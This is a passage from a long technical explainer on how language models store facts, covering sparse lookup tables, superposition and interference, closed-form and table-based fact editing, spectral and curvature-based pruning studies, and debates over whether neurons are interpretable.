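Reducing the tables from eight bits per number to about one lowered scores by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA's subjects and 1.5 on the most popular. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this loss by reading a one-bit version of every row first and fetching more detail only where the gate was large. This used an average of 2.1 bits per number and lowered scores by about 0.2 points. A sparse table can therefore also use its physical memory more efficiently than its original format suggests.

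However, a table doesn't always help. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 language models, describes two models that learned to close the gates on their tables. The tables had 1.8 billion weights in one model and 600 million in the other, and removing them had almost no effect on performance. The report attributes this to collisions, in which several phrases share a row. The larger model had about 1.7 million rows per table for phrases from 805 billion tokens of text. DeepSeek's tables are more than a hundred times as large in total, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the models differ in many other ways.

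Collisions are unavoidable in this design because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about 99,000 different tokens after merging, which can form 9.8 billion two-token phrases alone. *TF-Engram* (2026) argues that a row shared by unrelated phrases can't give a clean signal for any of them, and proposes a larger table on a solid-state drive instead. Using eight tables reduces the problem, because two phrases that collide in one table seldom collide in the others. But each phrase is then spread over eight rows that it shares with many other phrases, so even a sparse table relies on some superposition.

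### How often a model has to see a fact

Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Any statement of the fact counts as an exposure, whatever its wording. In one pass through a large collection of web pages, a model might encounter the capital of the United States a million times but an obscure person's birthplace only once or twice.

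More exposures to each fact also reduce the loss caused by irrelevant text. The loss was twentyfold at 100 exposures per fact, threefold at 300, and 1.3-fold at 1,000.

When models saw each fact 100 times in training, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as models with the gated MLP layers of LLaMA and Mistral. At 1,000 exposures, the difference almost disappeared. The gated layers can hold the facts but are harder to train, so a model may fail to learn a fact even when it has room for it.

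In principle, dense storage doesn't require repetition. The outer-product rule stores a fact by adding one term to the matrix, even though that term changes almost every weight. Gradient descent in a whole transformer does take a thousand exposures, but it has to find suitable keys and values as well as store the links between them.

### Does sharing cause the plateau?

Zucchet and colleagues provide the best evidence on why their models stalled before learning about particular people. The models quickly learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Their scores then plateaued at the best score possible without information about any individual.

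If crowded weights caused the plateau, it should persist for as long as the facts share weights. The researchers tested a different explanation, that the model first has to learn where to look:

1. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it at different points in training.
2. They started a new model from scratch but replaced its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, with those of a saved copy.
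3. They compared how quickly the new model learned with patterns from before, during and after the plateau.

When the new model used attention patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau, although it still had to store every fact in its own shared weights. In normal training, the model attends increasingly to a person's name when predicting an attribute as the plateau progresses. Until this connection forms, the error signal from a wrong birthplace is spread over irrelevant words, and little reaches the name, where the MLP layers could store the fact.

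Sharing therefore accompanies the plateau but doesn't seem to cause it. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent architecture. The length of the plateau depended more on the data than on the size of the model. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, unless the imbalance was so great that the model overfitted to the common ones. Training on a small group first and then on everyone worked even better. The small group was enough for the model to learn where to find the relevant information, and equal exposure afterwards helped it learn the remaining people.

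These experiments don't show whether interference slows learning after the plateau. If it does, sparse memory might help. Berges and colleagues compared a dense 8-billion-weight model with one that had an additional 64 billion memory weights. The memory model led by 8.8 points on MMLU after 200 billion training tokens and by 3.4 points after a trillion. They suggest that memory layers help models learn facts faster. But the extra weights alone could explain the early lead, because no dense model in the comparison had as many weights.

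### Learning new facts without losing old ones

The evidence against sharing is much stronger when a trained model has to learn something new. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a model on biographies of new people, its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The loss was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover later but didn't prevent the initial drop.

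The attention patterns hardly changed during this collapse, so the model was still attending to the right tokens. A network with a single hidden layer and no attention showed the same behaviour on a simple association task. The researchers conclude that new key-value pairs in the MLP layers corrupt the old ones. Part of the difficulty is that the models gave confident wrong answers about people absent from their training data, and further training had to undo this confidence before the models could learn the right answers.

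Sparse memory should reduce the damage, because a new fact changes only the slots that the model reads for it. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) goes further and updates only the slots that the new text uses often and other text rarely uses. On factual questions, this gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than training all the weights or using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues added memory layers to an existing model with 500 million weights, which then learned new facts with little loss of other abilities. A model therefore doesn't need a sparse memory from the start to benefit from one. Both results come from factual tasks, and it is less clear how well the method works for skills.

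### Why editing one fact changes others

Instead of training further, one can calculate a change to a weight matrix that inserts a new fact directly. Meng and colleagues introduced this closed-form method. To make the matrix W return a new value v* for key k, they add

(v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

to W, where C is the sum of kkᵀ over all stored keys. Multiplying this change by k gives v* − Wk, exactly the correction needed.

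Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition* (2025), worked out what happens to every other fact. The output for another key kⱼ changes by p(v* − Wk), where

p = kᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The other fact's output doesn't change when p is 0, and shifts as much as the edited fact's output when p is 1. Each edit adds another such shift, so the errors build up over a long series of edits.

The matrix C⁻¹ corrects for overlap between keys as far as possible. For two keys that point in different directions in two dimensions, p is always 0, however much they overlap. With three keys at 120 degrees to each other, the correction cannot help and p is −0.5, so editing one fact pushes the outputs of the other two half as far in the opposite direction. If N keys fill d dimensions evenly, the squares of p for the other facts add up to N/d − 1. Interference is therefore zero as long as there are no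 more keys than dimensions, and unavoidable beyond that.

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap, p, between 128 facts in GPT-2, GPT-J and models from the Pythia and Llama families. They found some overlap in every layer. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large. Larger models had less overlap than smaller ones from the same family.

In the first layer of four models, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had a p above 0.95. After an edit changed the poet Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model also gave French as the native language of the dissident Bukovsky. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" overlapped almost completely too. Hu and colleagues suggest that such facts overlap because they are related, but there may be a simpler reason. The keys come from the last token of each name, and the names in each pair end in the same characters. The model has done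 little by the first layer to combine that token with the rest of the name.

Ordinary overlap between keys seems too weak to explain why long series of edits fail, although Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason. When many keys are spread evenly, the overlap p between two of them is typically about 1/√d, or 0.008 in a layer with d = 16,384 neurons. If the edits were independent and similar in size, the accumulated error would match the size of a single edit only after about 16,000 edits. Yet Hu and colleagues note that standard methods can ruin a model within dozens or hundreds. The rare large overlaps probably cause much of the damage, perhaps together with edits that are larger than necessary.

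### Editing a few rows of a table

Lookup tables make it possible to edit facts without changing the rest of the model. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a language model with such a table. They made 2,000 edits in sequence, each replacing a true fact with a false one, and tested the model on the edited prompts, rewordings of them and unrelated questions.

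| Method | Edited prompts | New wordings | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| Closed-form editing of experts | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Training only the subject's table rows | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

Training only the rows for the subject left unrelated facts almost intact, but the edit often failed when the question was worded differently. The model looks up rows by phrase rather than by fact. If an edit changes the row for "of Alex", the model may read a different row with the old information when a question contains "does Alex".

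EngramEdit reduces this problem in three steps:

1. The model writes several versions of each question, with different words before the subject.
2. The method finds one change to the table's output that produces the new answer for all these versions.
3. It calculates the row changes that come closest to this target for all the edits in a batch, with a larger penalty for changing rows that other text uses often.

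The last step is a least-squares problem, as in closed-form editing of dense weights. It is necessary because different edits still share rows. When Cai and colleagues instead calculated the changes separately for each wording, many more edits failed. Most of the remaining damage also involved shared rows. Over 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions occurred when the question used an edited row. Even so, after 5,000 edits the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

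The remaining failures on new wordings have a different cause. About 2% of the new wordings used none of the rows edited for that fact, and these accounted for half of the failures.

The edited facts were also harder to use when the model reasoned without writing out its steps. On questions that required several facts in a row, EngramEdit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when the model had to answer immediately, but it was nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative when the model wrote out its steps. Once the model writes a name down, the name is part of the text and can trigger the edited rows.

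### Do better models share less?

Dense models may also become less dense on their own. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, tested 20 open models with ten questions on each of 525 subjects from Wikipedia. For each subject, they identified the neurons whose activity differed most between questions about that subject and questions about others. They then switched off the top 10–50% of these neurons in every layer after the fifth.

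If a model stores a subject in neurons of its own, switching them off should harm answers about that subject and little else. The researchers therefore measured specialisation by switching off a subject's neurons, subtracting the accuracy on that subject from the accuracy on other subjects, and dividing the result by the original accuracy. Across the 20 models, this score correlated at 0.92 with accuracy on the full set of questions. In the Qwen1.5 family, it rose from 0.02 for the model with 500 million weights to 0.18 for the one with 14 billion. Subjects more popular on Wikipedia also had higher scores.

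Part of this correlation may come from how the score works. The questions had four possible answers, so a model that knows little about a subject already scores close to chance and has little accuracy to lose. The scores are also low even for the better Qwen1.5 models, so most of a model's knowledge of a subject was not confined to neurons specific to that subject. In snapshots from the training of OLMo 2 7B, accuracy began to rise well before specialisation did, so the model could evidently learn many facts without separating them first.

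To test for a causal effect, Hong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B further on texts about ten popular subjects, changing only the MLP output vectors of certain neurons:

| Neurons trained | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Qwen2 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 72% |
| All | 63% | 73% |
| Those most active for the subjects | 67% | 77% |
| All except the most active | 62% | 73% |
| A random set of the same size | 58% | 71% |

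Training the most active neurons worked best in both models, but the differences were smaller than the stated uncertainties of 10 to 30 percentage points. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because the model may already use these neurons to recall the subject. It is evidence that the choice of neurons matters, but only weak evidence that separating facts helps a model recall more of them.

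### What dense storage does better

Sharing lets a model apply what it learns about one thing to others, as when a network learns the common properties of animals. A table row for a phrase doesn't benefit in this way from similar phrases. In smaller experiments, Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and varied the share of inactive weights (those not used for a given token) that went to the table rather than to experts. The best models had 20–25% of these weights in the table. Models with about 60% in the table did no better than those with experts alone, and a larger share made them worse. Berges and colleagues found that replacing three MLP layers with memory layers improved a model, but replacing six cancelled out the gain.

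Dense layers also suit current hardware. Graphics processors multiply large matrices quickly, but reading scattered rows leaves much of their arithmetic capacity unused. The standard software for such lookups reached less than 400 gigabytes per second on a chip capable of 3,350, but Berges and colleagues wrote their own and reached about 3,000. They also found that large memory layers could make training unstable. Hardware is less of an obstacle now, as the tables in recent models from DeepSeek and Qwen show, but the tables still take up a lot of memory. On a machine with eight processors, DeepSeek's use 23.6 gibibytes of each processor's memory. Chen and colleagues compressed them to 3.0 gibibytes, and the freed memory let them process text 11–31% faster.

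A dense matrix needs no addressing scheme, since every weight takes part in every recall, and it tolerates small changes in the query. A hash function doesn't, because changing one word of a phrase leads to unrelated rows. Experts and memory layers can tolerate small differences, but they depend on a router or a set of keys that must be trained to send each token to the right place. If the router or keys select the wrong place, the model can't retrieve the fact, however cleanly the weights store it.

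## Where facts lie in the spectrum of trained weights

If a model stored its facts in a few strong directions, as principal component analysis would, deleting the weaker directions of its weight matrices would leave those facts intact. A rival hypothesis is that the strong directions hold only shared structure, while arbitrary facts need many weak ones. If so, deleting the weak directions should preserve general abilities but destroy facts, starting with those that have the least in common with others.

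Researchers have run such tests on language models since 2023, and their results seem to contradict each other, partly because the tests rank directions in different ways.

### Three meanings of "weak"

- Variance of activations: how much the vectors entering a layer vary along a direction. This ranking gives the principal components. It requires a sample of text and ignores the layer's weights.
- Singular values of weights: how much the matrix amplifies an input direction. This ranking requires no text.
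- Curvature of the loss: how sharply the model's prediction error rises when part of a matrix changes slightly, averaged over a sample of text. This ranking also depends on what later layers do with the output.

The rankings can disagree completely. Suppose a layer has three connections, each from one input direction to one output direction. The input directions are at right angles to each other, as are the output directions, and the activations average zero. K-FAC, a common approximation, estimates a connection's curvature by multiplying the average squared activation along its input direction by the average squared gradient along its output direction. The gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to a change in the output.

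| Connection | Input variance | Singular value | Average squared gradient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 |

Someone who could keep only one connection would choose A by variance, B by singular value and C by curvature.

### A memory without shared structure

Random associations make a useful baseline because they have nothing in common. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated how the singular values of a matrix are distributed when it stores as many of them as it can. With the largest singular value scaled to 2, the density at σ is

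(1/π)√(4 − σ²)

which is highest at zero and falls to nothing at 2. The calculation relies on a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but the matrices they trained matched it closely.

Under this law, the strongest quarter of the directions holds 62% of the matrix's squared strength, and the strongest half holds 89%. The singular values fall off smoothly, with no natural cutoff. A square matrix of independent random numbers follows the same law, so singular values alone can't distinguish a memory packed with facts from noise.

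The earlier two-layer memory with a bottleneck of width d/4 can use only a quarter of the directions, which lowers its limit on p ln p / d² from 0.50 to 0.31. With half of the directions, the limit is about 0.46. Giorlandino and colleagues derived a formula for the limit, half the share of squared strength, which gives 0.45. They proved that matrices can reach these limits. They also proved that no matrix of limited rank can exceed them, but only for their simplified problem.

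Deleting directions from a finished memory does more harm the fuller the memory is. In an outer-product memory, keeping only the strongest quarter of the directions reduces the average score of right answers to 62% of its original value and the noise in wrong answers' scores to √0.62, or 79%. Right answers therefore stand out from the noise about a fifth less. A very large memory filled to 60% of its limit would still recall almost everything, but one at its limit would get most answers wrong. All facts would be affected alike, because each random association depends on all the directions.

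Superposition on its own therefore supports neither hypothesis. Facts can separate into strong and weak directions only if they differ, for example if some are more common or share structure, as the canary and the salmon do.

### Cutting small singular values

The first results on language models seemed to support the view that facts lie in the strong directions. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER) in *The Truth is in There*. LASER keeps only the strongest singular directions of a chosen weight matrix. They tried many combinations of matrix, layer and size of cut on a fifth of each dataset, then tested the best combination on the rest.

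On CounterFact, a set of questions about facts such as a person's mother tongue, the best cut raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, from 13.1% to 24.0%. Llama 2 7B improved only from 35.6% to 37.6%. The gains came mainly from cutting MLP matrices in later layers, while the same cuts in early layers hurt performance. GPT-J improved most on facts that were rare in its training data, and larger cuts did not make it lose answers it already had right.

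To find out what LASER removes, Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak directions. On questions that GPT-J had answered correctly only after LASER, it now answered with common words such as "of", or with a wrong answer of the right type. The weak directions evidently interfered with correct answers, but this doesn't mean that the strong directions of the same matrix held the facts.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, give an example that suggests another explanation. They applied LASER to the model Pythia-1B and compared its predictions for the next word after "Madrid is located in":

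| Model | "the" | "Spain" | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 49.9% | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| After LASER | 2.7% | 30.0% | 0.2% |

The word "the" is a valid continuation, since the full model continues with "the north of Spain". The full model also outputs "Spain" if the prompt ends with "in the country of". It therefore already stored the fact, and the cut removed a competing tendency to follow "in" with "the". The fact may reach the output through other layers, which LASER leaves unchanged.

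Chen and colleagues also studied a small associative memory in which each input is usually followed by its own answer and otherwise by one generic word. They proved that, with two inputs, the weaker singular direction stores the generic word. This is because giving the generic word a fixed share of the probability takes a smaller difference in scores than pushing the probability of the other input's answer towards zero. When only the stronger direction is kept, the memory gives the right answers almost every time, although it was trained to produce the generic word as well.

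In this memory, the weakest direction holds what the inputs have in common. This is the reverse of the canary example, where the shared properties came first. The memory learns next-word probabilities, while the linear networks in that example minimise squared error. A large singular value is therefore not a reliable sign of shared structure.

### Evidence that small singular values matter

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, took a Pythia model with 410 million weights and deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type. Deleting the largest tenth substantially harmed the model, whichever type of matrix they chose. But in the MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, more than deleting a tenth from the middle did.

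Staats and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, an older language model, which they fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made little difference, but deleting them afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. They suggest that this resolves the conflict with LASER, because Sharma and colleagues had not fine-tuned their models before deleting singular values.

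Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest singular values also mattered in Pythia, which wasn't fine-tuned. The two studies measured different things. LASER improved GPT-J's answers to factual questions, but it also made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 4.8 to as much as 5.0.

Staats and colleagues treat departures from the singular values of a random matrix as signs of learning. They found such departures at both ends of the spectrum in many MLP matrices. The singular vectors at the ends also aligned more closely with principal components of the activations than those in the middle did. A lack of departures doesn't show that a matrix has learned nothing, since a matrix full of random associations also has the singular values of a random matrix.

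In a follow-up, *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, Luan, Xu and Xu (2026) changed the balance between strong and weak directions without deleting any. They raised the singular values of two matrices in every MLP layer to the power 1 + α, then rescaled them to keep their geometric mean the same. With α = −0.15, a value ten times that mean falls to about seven times the mean, and one at a tenth of the mean rises to about a seventh.

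If the strong directions held the facts, strengthening them should help factual recall more than other abilities. Across five Llama and Qwen models, strengthening them a lot tended to harm language understanding and deduction most. But moderate flattening, which favours the weak directions, sometimes improved factual scores, and the effects varied between models and tasks. The largest gains are hard to interpret because Luan and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best of several settings and to report its score. For example, flattening raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school maths problems from 32% to 55% when it had to answer without writing out its steps.

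### Cutting directions with little variance

Deleting low-variance directions from the activations is the most direct test of the principal-component hypothesis. *Beyond Variance* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) kept half of the directions in Mistral-7B, choosing them either by variance alone or by a method that also uses gradients to estimate how much each direction affects the loss. LAMA is a test of factual recall.

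| Test | Original model | Top half by variance | Top half by effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 54.1 | 42.8 | 50.4 |
| MMLU | 62.3 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| BBH | 49.8 | 41.2 | 45.5 |

Keeping only the high-variance half of the directions lowered the model's LAMA score by 21%, but keeping a different half of the same size avoided most of that loss. Some low-variance directions therefore matter for facts. Shihab and colleagues go further and conclude that variance-based compression preserves grammar while discarding facts. The scores don't show such a clean split, because performance on BBH, the reasoning test, also fell by 17%.

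Low-variance directions can also carry information that has little to do with a text's topic. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model trained on two datasets in sequence. A linear probe on the activations could identify which dataset an item came from, although the two datasets overlapped completely along the first two principal components. The first ten components accounted for less than 30% of the variance. The probe detected when the model learned an item rather than what it learned, but a plot of the first two components would have missed this information.

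### Cutting directions with low curvature

The best evidence for the rival hypothesis comes from Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They edited three late MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, in four steps:

1. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and recorded the activations entering each matrix and the gradients at its output.
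2. They found the main directions of the activations and of the gradients. Each pair of an input direction and an output direction defines one component of the matrix.
3. They ranked these components by K-FAC's estimate of their curvature and kept the highest-ranked ones until these accounted for 60% of the total.
4. They set the remaining components to zero.

The table shows the accuracy before and after the edit. For memorised text, it gives the share of passages that the model continued word for word.

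| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised web text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Memorised quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts about often obscure subjects (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Boolean logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

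The model lost about 5% of its score on the version of TriviaQA that supplies a text containing the answer, but 17% on the version that requires it to recall the answer. The edit therefore harmed recall more than the ability to understand and answer such questions.

Merullo and colleagues also found that accuracy changed by only a few points on the most common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. Their frequency ranking of relations is rough and comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, the pattern fits the idea that common facts rely more on shared directions and rare facts more on directions of their own.

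Memorised text depends on low-curvature directions, even though earlier research had found that the loss is especially sharp around memorised examples. Both findings can hold because the curvature of a direction is averaged over many passages. A direction with a curvature of 1,000 on one passage in a million and none elsewhere has an average curvature of only 0.001, compared with 1 for a direction that has a curvature of 1 on every passage. Each memorised passage can therefore depend on its own sharp direction, which looks flat in the average.

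The same averaging limits what the result shows about facts. The ranking favours directions that many texts use, so the weights for a rare fact should rank low almost by definition, provided they are separate from those for common facts. The experiment adds evidence that they are at least partly separate. If rare facts relied entirely on the directions used for reasoning and reading, the edit could not have harmed recall of those facts while sparing reasoning and reading.

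Even so, the model kept around three-quarters or more of its score on each factual test, perhaps because the other layers were intact or because many facts partly rely on high-curvature directions. Low curvature is not specific to facts, since arithmetic, a general skill, suffered more than factual recall. In one problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised such sums or needs rarely used directions for precise calculations.

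### Curvature compared with the other rankings

Merullo and colleagues also tried deleting weak singular directions from the weights. This reduced verbatim recall of web text to 3.0% and of quotations to 17.5%, almost the same as with the curvature edit, and gave slightly lower perplexity. Choosing between singular values and curvature therefore made little difference to recall of memorised text, at least after they had searched for the best settings for each.

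The two rankings differed more when the researchers measured how strongly different texts activate each direction. In one layer, the lowest-curvature half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text, while the highest-curvature tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Singular directions showed no consistent order. The input directions in the curvature ranking are principal components of the activations, calculated without subtracting the average. Memorised text therefore relies more on certain principal components, but not necessarily on those with the least variance, because Merullo and colleagues ranked them by curvature.

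Image classifiers that had memorised random labels showed a similar separation, which generally became sharper with more weight decay. This fits the earlier finding that weight decay pushes linear networks towards principal components and removes the weakest distinctions first.

K-FAC is only an approximation, so Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the experiment with exact calculations for each layer of small networks. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures and on 500 images of pure noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. When they kept only about 45 of the highest-curvature directions in the first layer, the classifier recognised ordinary pictures almost as well as before but got less than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, no cutoff separated memorisation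 of the noise images from recognition of ordinary pictures.

The choice of data mattered too. In another experiment, a tenth of the ordinary pictures had wrong labels. When Bernstein and colleagues combined the calculations for all the layers, they could separate the memorised labels from general ability if they measured curvature on correctly labelled pictures, but not if they used a sample of the full training set. Some individual layers still showed the separation with that sample. A direction's rank therefore depends partly on the data used to measure it, and a fact that is rare in one collection of text may be common in another.

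They also analysed a linear model to find out when deleting weak directions removes something useful. The model has n training examples, r useful features and d random features with a variance of 1. A useful feature becomes indistinguishable from the random ones if its variance is below

1 + √(d/(n − r)).

With 100 random features and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5, so a useful feature with a variance of 1.2 would be lost along with the noise. When few labels were wrong, keeping every direction gave the best predictions. Rare facts could also be lost, because they contribute little to the average even though they are useful.

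### Why rare facts gained in one study and lost in another

LASER helped most with rare facts, whereas the curvature edit harmed them most. Both results can be right because the studies measured different kinds of change. Sharma and colleagues counted answers that GPT-J ranked below other words before the cut and ranked first after it. Merullo and colleagues found a drop in answers that OLMo-2 could already give. A cut can remove support for a competing word in one model and for a fact in another.

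Sharma and colleagues searched for the matrix and the cut that most improved accuracy on each task, so their search would have rejected a cut that erased many facts. Merullo and colleagues instead searched for edits that suppressed memorised text while preserving general performance. They also changed two matrices in each of three layers, which left the model fewer ways to compensate than a cut to a single matrix.

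The results fit the strict form of the principal-component hypothesis least well. It holds that the leading directions are enough to recall facts, but models that kept only the high-variance half of their activations, or the high-curvature part of a few matrices, lost facts. The rival hypothesis fits the curvature results better, since common facts survived and recall of rare ones got worse. Neither hypothesis fits all the singular-value results, because directions with small singular values sometimes carried competing words and sometimes helped the model predict text.

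A decisive comparison would rank one model's directions in all three ways, make cuts of the same size and test the same facts. Merullo and colleagues came closest, but they tested factual recall only after the curvature edit, not the singular-value edit.

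## Are facts spread over neurons in real language models?

Deleting directions from a weight matrix can reveal which of them a model needs for its facts, but not what those directions mean. Many researchers have looked for meaning in individual neurons instead, which are natural units because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. If facts share neurons, they could do so in three ways:

- Arbitrary packing: unrelated facts share a neuron because they seldom come up together. Knowing one thing that excites the neuron then gives almost no clue to the others.
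- Principal-component-like packing: the real units are directions of large shared variation, each spread over many neurons, so a single neuron is a mixture of them.
- Readable sharing: facts share a neuron because they have something in common, such as a topic or an answer.

Much of the field used to believe that models use arbitrary packing. In the autumn of 2026, several groups argued that language models mostly use readable sharing.

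### Why researchers gave up on neurons

By 2022, Anthropic researchers had reverse-engineered small transformers that contained only attention layers. In their Transformer Circuits Thread, they described MLP layers as a major obstacle to further progress because so many neurons responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example came from an image model, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

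Attempts to describe neurons in words also went badly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used a language model to explain neurons automatically, and only about 1.7% of them were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

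In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work out how neurons recall facts. They studied the narrow task of naming the sport that an athlete plays. They cut a pretrained model down to five MLP layers, which turned the summed tokens of a name into a vector from which a linear probe could read the sport. This smaller network still got 86% of a filtered set of athletes right. The researchers ruled out some simple hypotheses about how its neurons did this but couldn't explain it, and Nanda considered the ambitious version of the project mostly a failure.

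The five layers act as a lookup table, and the lookup involves many neurons. This is good evidence that the model doesn't use one neuron per athlete. It is weaker evidence that the model packs facts into neurons arbitrarily, because the neurons may have had meanings that researchers couldn't detect with the tools of 2023.

### What a sparse autoencoder can't prove

Researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which search for directions that are easier to interpret than neurons. An autoencoder of this kind works in three steps:

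1. It multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The result is a list z of feature strengths, usually much longer than x.
2. It rebuilds x by adding up a set of learned directions, each multiplied by its entry in z.
3. Training reduces the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the entries of z, so that only a few are nonzero on any one input.

Researchers choose the length of z, so an autoencoder that finds more features than the network has neurons doesn't show that the network stores that many, even though many of the learned directions have clear meanings. In a 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers decomposed an MLP layer into more features than neurons because they already believed that the layer probably used superposition.

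Suppose someone trains an autoencoder with 8,000 directions on a layer of 1,000 neurons, each with one job. The autoencoder could copy the neurons and leave 7,000 directions unused. It could also split a neuron for French text into separate directions for French news, French recipes and so on, which Shi and colleagues describe as a known failure of the method. Such splitting would produce thousands of readable directions in a layer without any superposition.

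Good scores for sparse autoencoders don't settle the question either. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. They used this to trace circuits directly through neurons, where a circuit is the chain of units that leads to a given output.

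In the text-embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied, sparse autoencoder features were far more stable than principal components across different collections of text. This favours sparse units over principal components, but neurons can also be sparse units.

### The case that researchers misread the evidence

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the older view. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read, and the circuit became an early example of superposition. When Cammarata returned to it, he found that nothing reads that combination of neurons. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

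The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed even harder to understand, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture for overloading the late layers, and weak tools for making the problem look worse. He trained a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable.

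This weakens the historical case for arbitrary packing, since the disorder disappeared without any extra neurons. It is weaker evidence about how facts are stored, because a language model also has to remember birthplaces and other associations that follow no rule, while an image classifier can get far by recognising what cars have in common.

For language models, Cammarata counts poles rather than neurons. In the gated MLP layers of most current models, a neuron computes two numbers from the input, called gate and up, and its activation is

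SiLU(gate) × up

where SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. The activation can therefore have either sign:

| Gate | Up | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 |

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector w by its activation, so it adds a multiple of w at the positive pole and subtracts one at the negative pole. Different inputs can excite the two poles, so a neuron may look mixed only because an analysis combines them.

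In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. He found similar results in much larger models. The percentages depend on which activations are strong enough to count and on what counts as a single job, and he warns that they are not precise.

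Some neurons appeared to have unrelated jobs because the tools used to interpret them examined the wrong part of the text. A neuron for the Titanic also fired on texts that had nothing to do with the ship, often because the next word was "boat". The tool interpreted the neuron using only the preceding text, so its explanation left out this pattern.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were an arbitrary pair.

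This explanation needs careful testing because a chain of reasonable steps can connect almost any two things after the fact. Cammarata's best support for it is that he watched neurons develop during training, when the intermediate steps are visible. The 90% figure is less well supported because it comes from an informal essay and depends on what the person labeling the neurons counts as related.

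### Predicting what a neuron will do

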